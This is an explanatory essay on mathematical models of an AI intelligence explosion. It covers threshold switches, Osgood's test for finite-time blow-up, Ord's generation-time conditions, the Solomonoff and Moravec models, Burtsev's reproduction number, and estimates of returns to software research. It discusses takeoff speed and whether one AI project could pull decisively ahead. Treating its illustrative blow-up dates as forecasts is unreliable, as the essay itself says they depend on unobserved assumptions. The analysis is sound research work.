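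The value of s determines how fast growth is after the switch, so a sudden switch can lead to a fairly slow takeoff. With a sharp switch, the growth rate jumps from c to c + s × I_AGI. If s = 2 in the example, the rate jumps from 1 to 9 and the blow-up comes 0.12 units later. If s = 0.1, the rate rises only from 1 to 1.4 and the blow-up takes another 1.25 units, nearly as long as the whole climb to the threshold.

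Martin found that changing the outside effort or the threshold mostly moves the takeoff earlier or later. But the threshold also affects how much the growth rate jumps at the switch. If the switch comes at level 8, the rate jumps from 1 to 9. If it comes at level 0.1, the rate rises from 1 to 1.1, which is too small a change to notice, and the blow-up is still 2.4 units away. Both switches are instantaneous, but the jump is larger at level 8 because the system is already eight times as powerful as the whole outside effort when it starts improving itself.

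### Doubling times and competing projects

Martin also looked for settings that would satisfy Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling. Making the switch gradual wasn't enough, and he had to raise s to 5 as well. He then stretched the time scale so that growth without self-improvement doubled output about every 23 years, as in the world economy.

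| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual switch | 9 years | 4 years | about 1 year |
| Sharp switch | 23 years | 23 years | about 1 year |

The gradual case passes the test, but in the sharp case a one-year doubling occurs with no intermediate stage. Martin called applying the model to the real economy an "irresponsible assumption". He found these settings on his second try. He gives the threshold as 3, but the equation gives his figures only with a threshold of 4 (and d = 0.5). With a threshold of 3, the second doubling in the sharp case would take 14 years.

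The order of events is probably more useful than the dates. With the settings that fit, the gradual economy reaches infinity about 15 years after the start, and the sharp one after about 48. People in the gradual economy see growth speed up well before the end, but they have less time in total. Whether a gradual takeoff leaves more time to prepare in this model therefore depends on whether that time is counted from the visible speed-up or from the start.

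Matthew Barnett, commenting on Martin's post, thought the two camps disagreed more about locality than about speed. Locality here means whether one project would pull ahead of the rest of the world or many would advance together. Martin answered that the disagreement about locality follows from the one about abruptness, since a project that suddenly gains the ability to improve itself can leave the others behind. He added that smooth growth could have the same result if it was fast enough for a lead of a few months to be decisive.

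A hyperbola supports this point. Suppose two projects' capabilities follow the curve 1/(t* − t), with the second three months behind the first. A year before the leader's blow-up date, the leader is 25% ahead. With a month left, it is four times as capable as its rival, though neither curve has a jump or a kink. But this calculation assumes the projects share nothing. If they copy each other's methods or sell each other their improvements, the gap may stay small. Martin's equation contains a single I, which could stand for one project or for the whole world's AI, so it can't settle Barnett's question.

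### Why the kink is an assumption

In all of these models, the pace of improvement is a function of the current level. As long as the pace is finite, the level can't jump, because it has to pass through every value in between. If the function is smooth, the pace also changes smoothly, so there is no kink either. The level could jump only if something outside the model changed it, such as a company connecting a warehouse of new computers overnight. A kink requires a step in the function, which Bostrom's model has because the system's contribution switches on all at once. Martin's model has a step only when d is infinite. So neither model can be evidence that takeoff will be discontinuous.

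In the nuclear pile that Yudkowsky uses as an analogy, a small change in a rod's position completely changed the final outcome, but the neutron level didn't jump at that moment. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team pulled out the neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, the level kept climbing. Smooth laws often have thresholds of this kind, including the one at p = 1. *Why AI may not foom* argues that the analogy offers little insight into how long self-improvement would take, because the time between generations of neutrons is so short.

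A smooth law can still look like a kink to people who live through it. With d = 10 and the other settings from the worked example, f rises from 10% to 90% between levels 3.78 and 4.22. If ordinary growth doubles output every 23 years, that rise takes about 17 months, so annual data would appear to show a kink even though the curve has none. The practical question is how quickly AI becomes able to do AI research, and how capable it already is in other ways when that happens.

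### Whether the ability to do AI research arrives suddenly

Capable AI could arrive suddenly if researchers had built every part of it except one missing insight, since adding that insight could make the whole system work at once. Bostrom considers this possibility, and Martin attributes a similar view to Yudkowsky's institute, that self-improvement is close to all-or-nothing and AGI probably depends on a few key ideas. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* objects that single insights rarely have such large effects, and that one could make the same argument about any project. This objection is reasonable, but it makes a sudden arrival unlikely without ruling it out.

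Bostrom also expected a new AI to have unused resources available. A system that reached human level could quickly read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it far more hardware. In another comment under the notes, a reader asks why anyone would have a human-level AI that reads very fast but hasn't already read most of the internet. Its developers would presumably have used every easy source of improvement earlier. Someone suggests in reply that weaker systems might not be able to read at all, but concedes that the sudden arrival of reading would then need explaining. Later developments support the sceptics on this point. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text from the beginning, so a later system has much less left to discover there.

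Yudkowsky gives a better argument for suddenness with his example of engineers who gain little from faster chips until they run on them. Grace's notes contain a similar calculation about Google. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, which is far too little to notice. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, the same 10% improvement would speed up the company by nearly 10%. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a related hypothesis, in which the critical threshold comes when AI can handle the whole research cycle by itself. In the Google example, however, the feedback grows with the share of the work that the products do, without a threshold, so it becomes strong suddenly only if that share rises suddenly. Whether it does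 depends on how AI takes over research, task by task.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists AI systems that found better training algorithms in 2016, designed a faster method of matrix multiplication in 2022 and helped write the code for new AI systems by 2026. So AI has contributed to AI research for years without being able to do all of it, which rules out a perfectly sharp switch. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that every feedback loop contains time lags, which make an extremely sudden change less likely.

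None of this determines how steep the rest of the rise will be. In the worked example, an AI at level 2 makes growth 54% faster than the outside world's effort alone would if d = 0.5, but only 4% faster if d = 2. Someone who measured how much AI currently speeds up research, and how quickly that figure was rising, could therefore tell a gradual switch from a fairly steep one if f is a logistic curve. If it isn't, the early measurements could fit a steep final rise just as well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the feedback law.

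## Feedback that takes time: Solomonoff, Moravec, Ord and Burtsev

In every model so far, an improvement speeds up research the moment someone makes it. In practice, a company has to train the new model or build the new chip before anyone can use it. Including this delay removes the vertical asymptote from most of these models, though it doesn't always make them slow. A test for asymptotes that works for any feedback law, including laws that aren't powers, helps explain why.

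### Osgood's test

Take any law dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the pace of improvement at level A. If the pace is 5 units a year, the next unit takes about a fifth of a year. In general a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at the date t* if this integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. The pace f must also be positive at every level of A, because A stops rising where f is zero. This is Osgood's test, which Roth's reader had used. For a power law, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, which agrees with the solution of Roth's model.

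Adding up doubling times gives the same answer. The table starts each law at A = 2 and shows how long particular doublings take.

| f(A) | 1st doubling | 10th doubling | 100th doubling | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| A ln A | 0.69 | 0.095 | 0.010 | infinite |
| A (ln A)² | 0.72 | 0.013 | 0.00014 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.0005 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

Under A ln A, the nth doubling takes about 1/n units of time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, though very slowly, so there is no asymptote. Growth is still superexponential. The first thousand doublings take 6.9 units of time and the first million take 13.8. The curve 2^(2^t) follows this law, apart from a constant factor. Squaring the logarithm brings the asymptote back.

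In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggests that A ln A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same law to a power law with an exponent above 1, because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord considers the range of such laws narrow. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth could fall outside that range.

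### What a measured exponent can show

Osgood's integral runs to infinity, but data stop at the highest level anyone has reached. Climbing through any finite range where f is positive takes a finite time, so whether the total time is finite depends entirely on f at levels nobody has observed.

Suppose A grows at the rate A ln A, and researchers measure that rate when A is 1,000 and again when it is a million. The power law that fits both measurements has p = 1.10 and predicts a blow-up 0.72 units of time after the second measurement. At that time, A will be about two trillion, which is still finite. The exponent of A ln A at any level is 1 + 1/ln A. It is above 1 everywhere, but it produces no asymptote because it falls towards 1 as A grows.

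The mistake can also go the other way. A law with an exponent of 0.9 over the measured range might have an exponent of 1.5 above that range, perhaps because AI had taken over part of the research that people used to do.

Growth rates can mislead in the same way. Ord gives the example of a capability measure growing by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reaches infinity, but someone who knew only power laws would conclude that it was growing hyperbolically. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know whether the exponent is rising or falling.

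*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes that operators of AI systems log power use, bandwidth, data and benchmark scores, and use them to estimate how the pace of improvement varies with capability. The estimates would either certify that no blow-up can happen or flag that one might. The relevant theorems are sound. A blow-up happens if the pace stays above a power law with exponent p above 1 at every capability level beyond some point, and doesn't happen if the pace stays below a law that gives an infinite Osgood integral. But the proposed tests use a window of past data, which can't establish that either condition holds at all higher levels.

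Physical limits on a data centre do not by themselves stop capability from reaching infinity in the model. A fixed power supply caps how many bits the data centre can erase per second, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and its cables can carry only so much data. Jafari and colleagues bound the pace of improvement by Φ(I) × φ, where φ is the capped rate of information processing and Φ(I) is how much improvement a given amount of processing yields at capability I. The power supply limits φ but not Φ. If Φ(I) = I², an AI's capability still reaches infinity in a data centre with constant power, because the AI uses the same electricity more and more effectively.

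The theorem on resource limits therefore also requires Φ to have an infinite Osgood integral, which again depends on how Φ behaves at levels nobody has observed. If an operator did know that the integral was infinite, the power cap alone would rule out a blow-up, and the measured exponent would be unnecessary.

One of the proposed tests also has a statistical flaw. Its null hypothesis is that p is at most 1, and failing to reject it counts towards the safety certificate. Suppose the data give p = 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3. This estimate is too noisy to reject p = 1 at the usual 5% level, so it counts in favour of safety even though it is above 1. Noisier data therefore make the certificate easier to get. The paper also describes a stricter version, in which the upper end of the estimated range has to be below 1. Even a correct certificate would only rule out growth to infinity in finite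 time. A system that followed A ln A could qualify for one and then double a thousand times in 6.9 units of time.

### Improvement in steps

Ord points out that feedback between a microphone and its own loudspeaker builds in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, and the volume rises each time it does. The steps are usually too short to hear, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough. In AI research, however, one trip around the loop can take months or years.

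Take the rule A → A + A², applied once per unit of time. Starting from 1, it gives

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, ...

After ten steps the number has 209 digits, but it is still finite. No rule of this kind can reach infinity in a finite time, because only finitely many steps fit into that time and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at t = 1, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

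The two versions differ in how often gains compound. In the continuous version, each tiny gain immediately contributes to further growth. If ten smaller steps replace the single big one, each adding A²/10, A reaches 6.1 at t = 1. A becomes infinite by then only if there are infinitely many steps.

That is possible only if the steps get shorter. The time one trip around the loop takes, from an improvement to the next improvement it makes possible, is the generation time. Ord proves that a stepped process reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when it meets two conditions:

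- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to an infinite total.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level however many steps there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many steps happen before some date, and by that date A has passed every finite level.

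Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord shows this by comparing two processes. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. Only the second reaches infinity in finite time, despite its much smaller gains, because its generation times have a finite sum of about 100.6.

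The process with no asymptote is the more worrying one for takeoff. If both start at A = 1, then after four generations, or about 2.1 units of time, it has reached a 620-digit number, while the process with an asymptote has reached 3.1. The latter takes about 63 units to reach 100, and nearly all of its remaining growth comes just before the asymptote.

Generation time and doubling time are different but easy to confuse. If A → A + A² happens once a month, A doubles about five times in the step from 42 to 1,806, and more times in each later step. Its doubling time falls toward zero, but the generation time stays at a month, so there is no asymptote. The hyperbola's doubling times also shrink, but it reaches infinity only because a continuous model lets every gain compound immediately.

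A smooth equation with a fixed delay behaves like the stepped version. Suppose the pace of research depends on how capable AI was six months ago. Over the next six months, the pace depends only on levels that AI has already reached. Those levels are all finite, so A is still finite at the end of the six months. The same argument applies to every later six-month period.

### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

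Ray Solomonoff published a model with an infinity in it three decades before most of this literature, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the work of computer scientists halved the price of computing every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he expected the price to halve every two years.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and v the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Let s be yearly spending on artificial scientists, in units where s = 1 would buy, at the starting price, as much capacity in a year as the whole human community has. Then

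dc/dt = s × v and d(ln v)/dt = 0.173 × c

The number 0.173 is ln 2 divided by 4, which makes v double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives v in terms of c, and then

dc/dt = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + s

When c is large, this is nearly a pure square law, with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.62 years if s = 1, after 11.11 years if s = 0.1 and after 21.51 years if s = 0.01. (Solving his equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) c reaches infinity with any positive budget, and cutting the budget to a hundredth delays this by only about 17 years, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

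He guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would have cost about $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to s = 0.1, which puts the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, and wrote that in science infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But with s = 0.1, c is still below 12 a year before the infinity and reaches 100 only about six weeks before it, so if the equation stops holding a year early, most of the hundredfold growth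 never happens.

Ord retells the model in steps. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI then does all the work of producing the next doubling. The AI researchers run on the new machines, so they work twice as fast and take one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

This resembles Yudkowsky's story of the chip engineers. Both of Ord's conditions hold, so speed reaches infinity after four years. It does so even when improvements come in discrete steps, because faster machines shorten the time each generation takes.

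### Moravec's weaker requirement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how much of this depends on Moore's law. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and assumed V = e^W, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. If computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V and so dV/dt = V². These are the same equations as in Yudkowsky's example of the chip engineers, with knowledge in place of the engineers' working time.

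The programmer Hal Finney, who had worked out similar equations himself, doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power. In an email quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), he expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. His worry is sensible, but diminishing returns of this kind don't remove the asymptote. Suppose knowledge grows only as the square root of computing power. Then dW/dt = V^(1/2) and dV/dt = V^(3/2), so p is still above 1, and V becomes infinite at t = 2 instead of t = 1. With a tenth root, it becomes infinite at t = 10.

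Moravec (2003) examined these exponents in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Even an exponent of 1.01 only postpones the infinity to t = 100. Returns have to diminish more severely to remove it. If knowledge grows only with the logarithm of computing power, the result is dV/dt = V ln V, which has no asymptote. The infinity can also be avoided by rejecting the assumption most responsible for it, that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed.

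Ord says Moravec also looked for the smallest speedup per generation that would be enough. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years, and each later generation takes two years divided by its speed relative to the first.

| Speed of the nth generation | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speedup) | 20 years | 2,000 years | infinite |
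| n | 5.9 years | 15.0 years | infinite |
| n² | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2^(n−1) (doubling) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

Speeds of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are enough to reach infinite speed in a finite time. They get there sooner than speeds that double each generation, because n² is ahead for the first few generations. If speeds instead rise as 1, 2, 3, 4, the thousandth generation arrives after 15 years and is a thousand times as fast as the first, which is one doubling about every year and a half. Machines that gain a fixed amount of speed each generation therefore get faster only exponentially over time. The border between the two outcomes lies at speeds of about n × log n × log log n and so on, the same expression that marks the border in Osgood's test.

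Moravec's argument therefore requires much less than a steady doubling of speed. But it does depend on the speedups continuing forever and shortening the whole time needed to produce each generation in proportion. Ord doubts both. Moore's law has required more and more researchers and money, chips have physical limits, and there is a limit to how fast a factory can produce a new generation, especially with a new method.

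### A shortest possible generation

Suppose, then, that no generation can take less than a week. The series begins as before, at 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. The seventh generation takes about 11 days. The eighth would take less than six days without the limit, so it takes a week. When it begins, a little under four years in, machines are 128 times as fast as they were at the start. From then on their speed doubles every week, so it grows exponentially but is finite at every date.

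Doubling every week still means growing by a factor of about a thousand every ten weeks. The next table shows how much the length of the shortest generation matters.

| Shortest generation | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | – | – |
| one week | 256 | about 10^18 | 97 digits |
| six months | 16 | 64 | 65,536 |
| one year | 8 | 16 | 512 |
| two years (no feedback) | 4 | 4 | 32 |

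Any minimum generation time, even one second, removes the asymptote. But the row for one year looks like fast technological progress, and the row for one week looks like an explosion even though its values stay finite. Estimating the shortest possible generation is therefore much more useful than proving that a minimum exists.

Ord thinks generation time very likely has a floor. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the process that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. Quick feedback loops like scaffold redesign soon run out of improvements if everything else stays the same, so they can't sustain an explosion alone. AI could shorten its successors' training, but Ord expects training time to reach some minimum too. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies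 to report their current generation times.

If generations have a minimum length and each brings a fixed percentage gain, an explosion goes through several phases. Ord starts from exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. A hyperbola might fit the superexponential phase well but be useless for the phases after it.

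The percentage gain per generation is also an assumption. If each generation adds a fixed amount, capability rises in a straight line once the floor is reached. If the gain per generation keeps growing, as in A → A + A², growth stays superexponential even with a floor. Progress can also be alarming without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

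### What a ceiling changes

A ceiling on capability has a different effect from a floor on generation time. Go back to the continuous law dA/dt = A², which starts at 1 and blows up at t = 1, and add a ceiling at a level M:

dA/dt = A² × (1 − A/M)

If M is a million, A reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999, almost exactly as it would without a ceiling, and passes 990,000 by t = 1.00002. The ceiling noticeably changes only the last part of the curve and barely delays the takeoff. If M is 10, A reaches 5 at t = 1.02, compared with t = 0.8 without a ceiling, and doesn't reach 9 until t = 1.33. Progress is still rapid, but few people would call it an explosion.

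So the argument about ceilings should be about how high they are. Ord lists several limits besides the ones on prediction that Benthall raised. Intelligence may depend on resources, and the solar system has only one star. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits well below the physical ones, and training data lack much of what an AI would need to know in some fields. An explosion might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Any of these lower ceilings could stop self-improvement before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though people who discuss it often assume it would end only there. Different explosions could also end at different levels.

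### Burtsev's reproduction number

Ord's theorem classifies a process by what happens after infinitely many generations. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences asks whether improvements are now leading to further improvements. To answer this, he uses a reproduction number, which works like the multiplication factor of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile.

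He measures capability x on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper it has become to complete a fixed set of tasks. When x rises by 0.69, the cost halves. The pace of progress depends on three things: the underlying research effort, the difficulty of further progress, and how much AI helps. In the simplest case

dx/dt = E × e^(−σx) × e^(g × earlier x)

E is the research effort, σ measures how quickly research gets harder as x rises, and g measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. "Earlier x" is the value of x one delay ago, because an improvement has to go through testing, training and deployment before it helps research. Some of AI's potential help is lost in that process, and g includes only what remains.

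Suppose someone finds an extra improvement that raises x by 0.01, and let σ = 1 and g = 1.5. Research immediately gets 1% harder. After the delay, better AI makes it 1.5% faster. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two effects:

R = g/σ = 1.5

The effects of an extra improvement grow if R is above 1, because it leads to more extra progress than it uses up, and fade if R is below 1. Without the delay, R = 1 is Roth's knife edge. Substituting A = e^x gives dA/dt = E × A^(1 + g − σ), so p is above 1 exactly when g is above σ.

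E doesn't appear in R. If a company doubles its research staff, progress is twice as fast, so the difficulty of research and AI's contribution both grow twice as fast, and the balance between them stays the same. A rich company can therefore make very rapid progress with R below 1, while a poor one may have made little progress so far even though its R is above 1. Burtsev notes that this holds only in his minimal model. More computing power could also raise g or shorten the delay, which would affect more than the speed of progress.

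Extra effort does make the effects of an improvement grow faster when R is above 1, but only up to a point. Imagine unlimited effort. After an extra improvement, research runs ahead until the added difficulty has cancelled AI's extra help, and then has to wait for the next round of help to arrive. The extra progress multiplies by R in each delay, however many people are working. Its growth rate can't exceed

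ln(R)/delay

With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is 0.81 a year, so the extra progress takes at least 0.85 years to double. The table shows how the growth rate approaches this limit when σ = 1 and x initially rises by 1 a year.

| Research effort | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| present level | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 times | 7 weeks | 1.02 years |
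| 100 times | 5 days | 0.87 years |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.85 years |

Increasing effort tenfold from its present level helps a great deal, but the next tenfold increase saves only about two months. A company in that position would do better to shorten its development cycle, since halving the delay halves the limit on the doubling time. Even with this limit, a cost advantage can grow quickly because x is a logarithm. Each time an extra gain in x doubles, the cost advantage is squared, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

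Burtsev also simulates research that gets steadily harder near a ceiling at x = 1. He places human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, uses a half-year delay, and sets the research effort so that human-level AI takes 24 years without feedback. The table gives the strength of feedback, g, before any losses in the development process.

| Strength of feedback | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Gap |
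|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 years | 96.0 years | 72.0 years |
| 0.5 | 21.4 years | 74.1 years | 52.8 years |
| 3 | 12.9 years | 24.7 years | 11.8 years |
| 6 | 8.4 years | 11.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 4.5 years | 5.0 years | 0.45 years |

With a strength of 0.5, superintelligence comes 22 years sooner even though R never comes close to 1. With a strength of 3, R exceeds 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before human-level AI, and peaks at roughly 1.06. This feedback shortens the gap from 72 years to 12, but most of the shortening happens while R is below 1. These takeoffs are therefore fast because feedback is strong over most of the range, not because R crosses 1.

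The dates mean little, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and picked the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of curve. Because of the ceiling, research becomes infinitely hard as x approaches 1, so R eventually falls below 1 in every row. A new research paradigm could raise the ceiling, so capability might rise in several bursts.

The reproduction number is also relevant to Barnett's question of whether one project would pull ahead. Suppose two companies would each have R = 0.7 alone, too low to sustain an explosion. If each also gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, an extra improvement in both leads to 1.1 times as much in the next round, which puts the pair above the threshold. Measuring R inside a single company could therefore miss an explosion already under way across the industry. Burtsev simulates a network of this kind, in which three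 research groups share their advances freely. Of his three competitive scenarios, this one has the shortest gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, 2.8 years, although its groups put in less research effort than those in the other two.

Estimating R requires knowing how much improvements in AI speed up later research and how quickly that research gets harder. Neither can be inferred from a fast rise in a benchmark score, because a large budget could produce the same rise. Burtsev found no direct estimates of either quantity, so his model can't yet show whether R is currently above or below 1 for AI research.

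## Returns to software research: the models that use measured estimates

The two effects in Burtsev's reproduction number also appear in a law that economists have fitted to data on human researchers in many fields. Several recent takeoff models apply this law with AI in place of the human researchers, and use historical data to estimate whether progress would accelerate.

### Jones's law of idea production

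The economist Charles Jones proposed the law in 1995 to describe the technology of a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The power λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 62% more progress. The power β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that percentage growth is proportional to A^(−β). If β = 0.5, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

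If the number of researchers is fixed, the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever β is positive, so percentage growth keeps falling. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by saying that better technology had allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to keep growing.

For technology to grow at a steady percentage, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If researchers grow at the rate g_L and technology at the rate g_A, this means that λ × g_L = β × g_A, and so

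r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

If the number of researchers doubles every two years and technology doubles every year, r is 2. When A is the efficiency of software, r is the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Cumulative and yearly input grow at the same rate under exponential growth, so either will do here.)

### Replacing the researchers with AI

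Now let A be the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research and has a fixed amount of computing power C, the effective number of researchers is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the feedback law with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Away from that threshold, p and r differ unless β = 1, because p − 1 = β × (r − 1). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 2 but p is 1.5.

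*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the growth exponent p, which makes it easy to confuse r and p. Someone who did so would still classify the curve correctly but would get the wrong date. In the example, taking p to be 2 instead of 1.5 would halve the time to the blow-up.

If λ = 1, the exponent is p = 2 − 1/r. Roth's model gave the same formula for the growth of intelligence, with his returns to research in place of r. Burtsev's reproduction number is also λ/β if AI labour grows in proportion to A. So these models have the same threshold, and a measurement of r would be relevant to all of them.

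Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since A counts how many equally able researchers the computers can run. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if the AI can do every part of the research, because running more copies of a system that can't choose good experiments doesn't give it that ability.

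*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies, which together write two papers a month. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r in the long run | Result |
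|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, ... | 2, 3, 4.5, ... | 0.63 | progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8, ... | 2, 2, 2, ... | 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1, ... | 1.7 | infinite after 8 months |

As with Alexander's breakthroughs, progress is steady when research gets harder exactly as fast as AI gets better at it.

Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, meaning that AI progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. They also show that progress can be fast for a while in the slowing case. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 82 days in total.

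### Estimating r from the history of research

Since r relates progress to research input, one can estimate it from what human researchers have achieved, before AI does any research. This assumes that a given amount of AI research will produce as much progress as the same amount of human research.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compares ways of doing this. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. It needs very little data, but it works best when both have grown exponentially, and it can mislead when λ is small. With more data, a researcher can estimate λ and β separately by regression, or fit a version of Jones's law that includes random variation. The law has three unknown constants, so estimating them takes at least four observations of A,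 even without noise.

Eth and Davidson report Epoch's estimates of r for several kinds of software. The third column gives the growth exponent for each estimate, assuming λ = 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Equivalent p | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% shorter |
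| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.38 | 23% shorter |
| Logic problem solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 | 39% shorter |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, the field in the table closest to modern AI. Epoch's estimate for this field used the number of researchers as the input and the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance as the output. The central value is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. They add that preliminary work at Epoch suggested a value at least as high for large language models. They conclude that r is probably above 1. This fits most of the table, but the range for image recognition includes values below 1, which would make progress slow down.

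The range understates the uncertainty because it leaves out possible errors in measuring input and output. Erdil and colleagues explain why neither measurement is reliable. For the efficiency of chess programs, the input could be the number of people working on the best chess programs, or the number working on game-playing programs worldwide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency and the narrow count both double every year, while the broad count doubles every two years. Then r is 1 with the narrow count and 2 with the broad one. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster than the broad one because it starts near zero.

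The output can be just as uncertain. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from models, which can give very different estimates. One estimate is that Chinese productivity grew 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another, based on a different series for the country's output, is near zero. Dividing these by the same growth in research would give a substantial r for the first estimate and an r near zero for the second. A software improvement may also save far more computing power on a large task than on a small one, so a single efficiency figure is always an average over tasks that researchers chose.

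Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research input should, at a minimum, fit the data better than the assumption that λ is zero, which would mean research effort has no effect on progress. They report that often no measure passes this test. Since research obviously does affect progress, the data must be too weak to reveal the effect, and such weak data are little help in determining whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

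For language models, the estimate of r depends heavily on which inputs are counted. Researchers who discussed the Epoch estimates online used rough figures in which algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, research staff 1.6-fold and computing power fourfold. If staff are the only input, r is ln 3.5/ln 1.6, or 2.7. If computing power is also an input, with a weight of 40%, the combined input grows 2.3-fold a year and r falls to 1.5. Epoch's estimate for image recognition counts only researchers, so it may also be too high.

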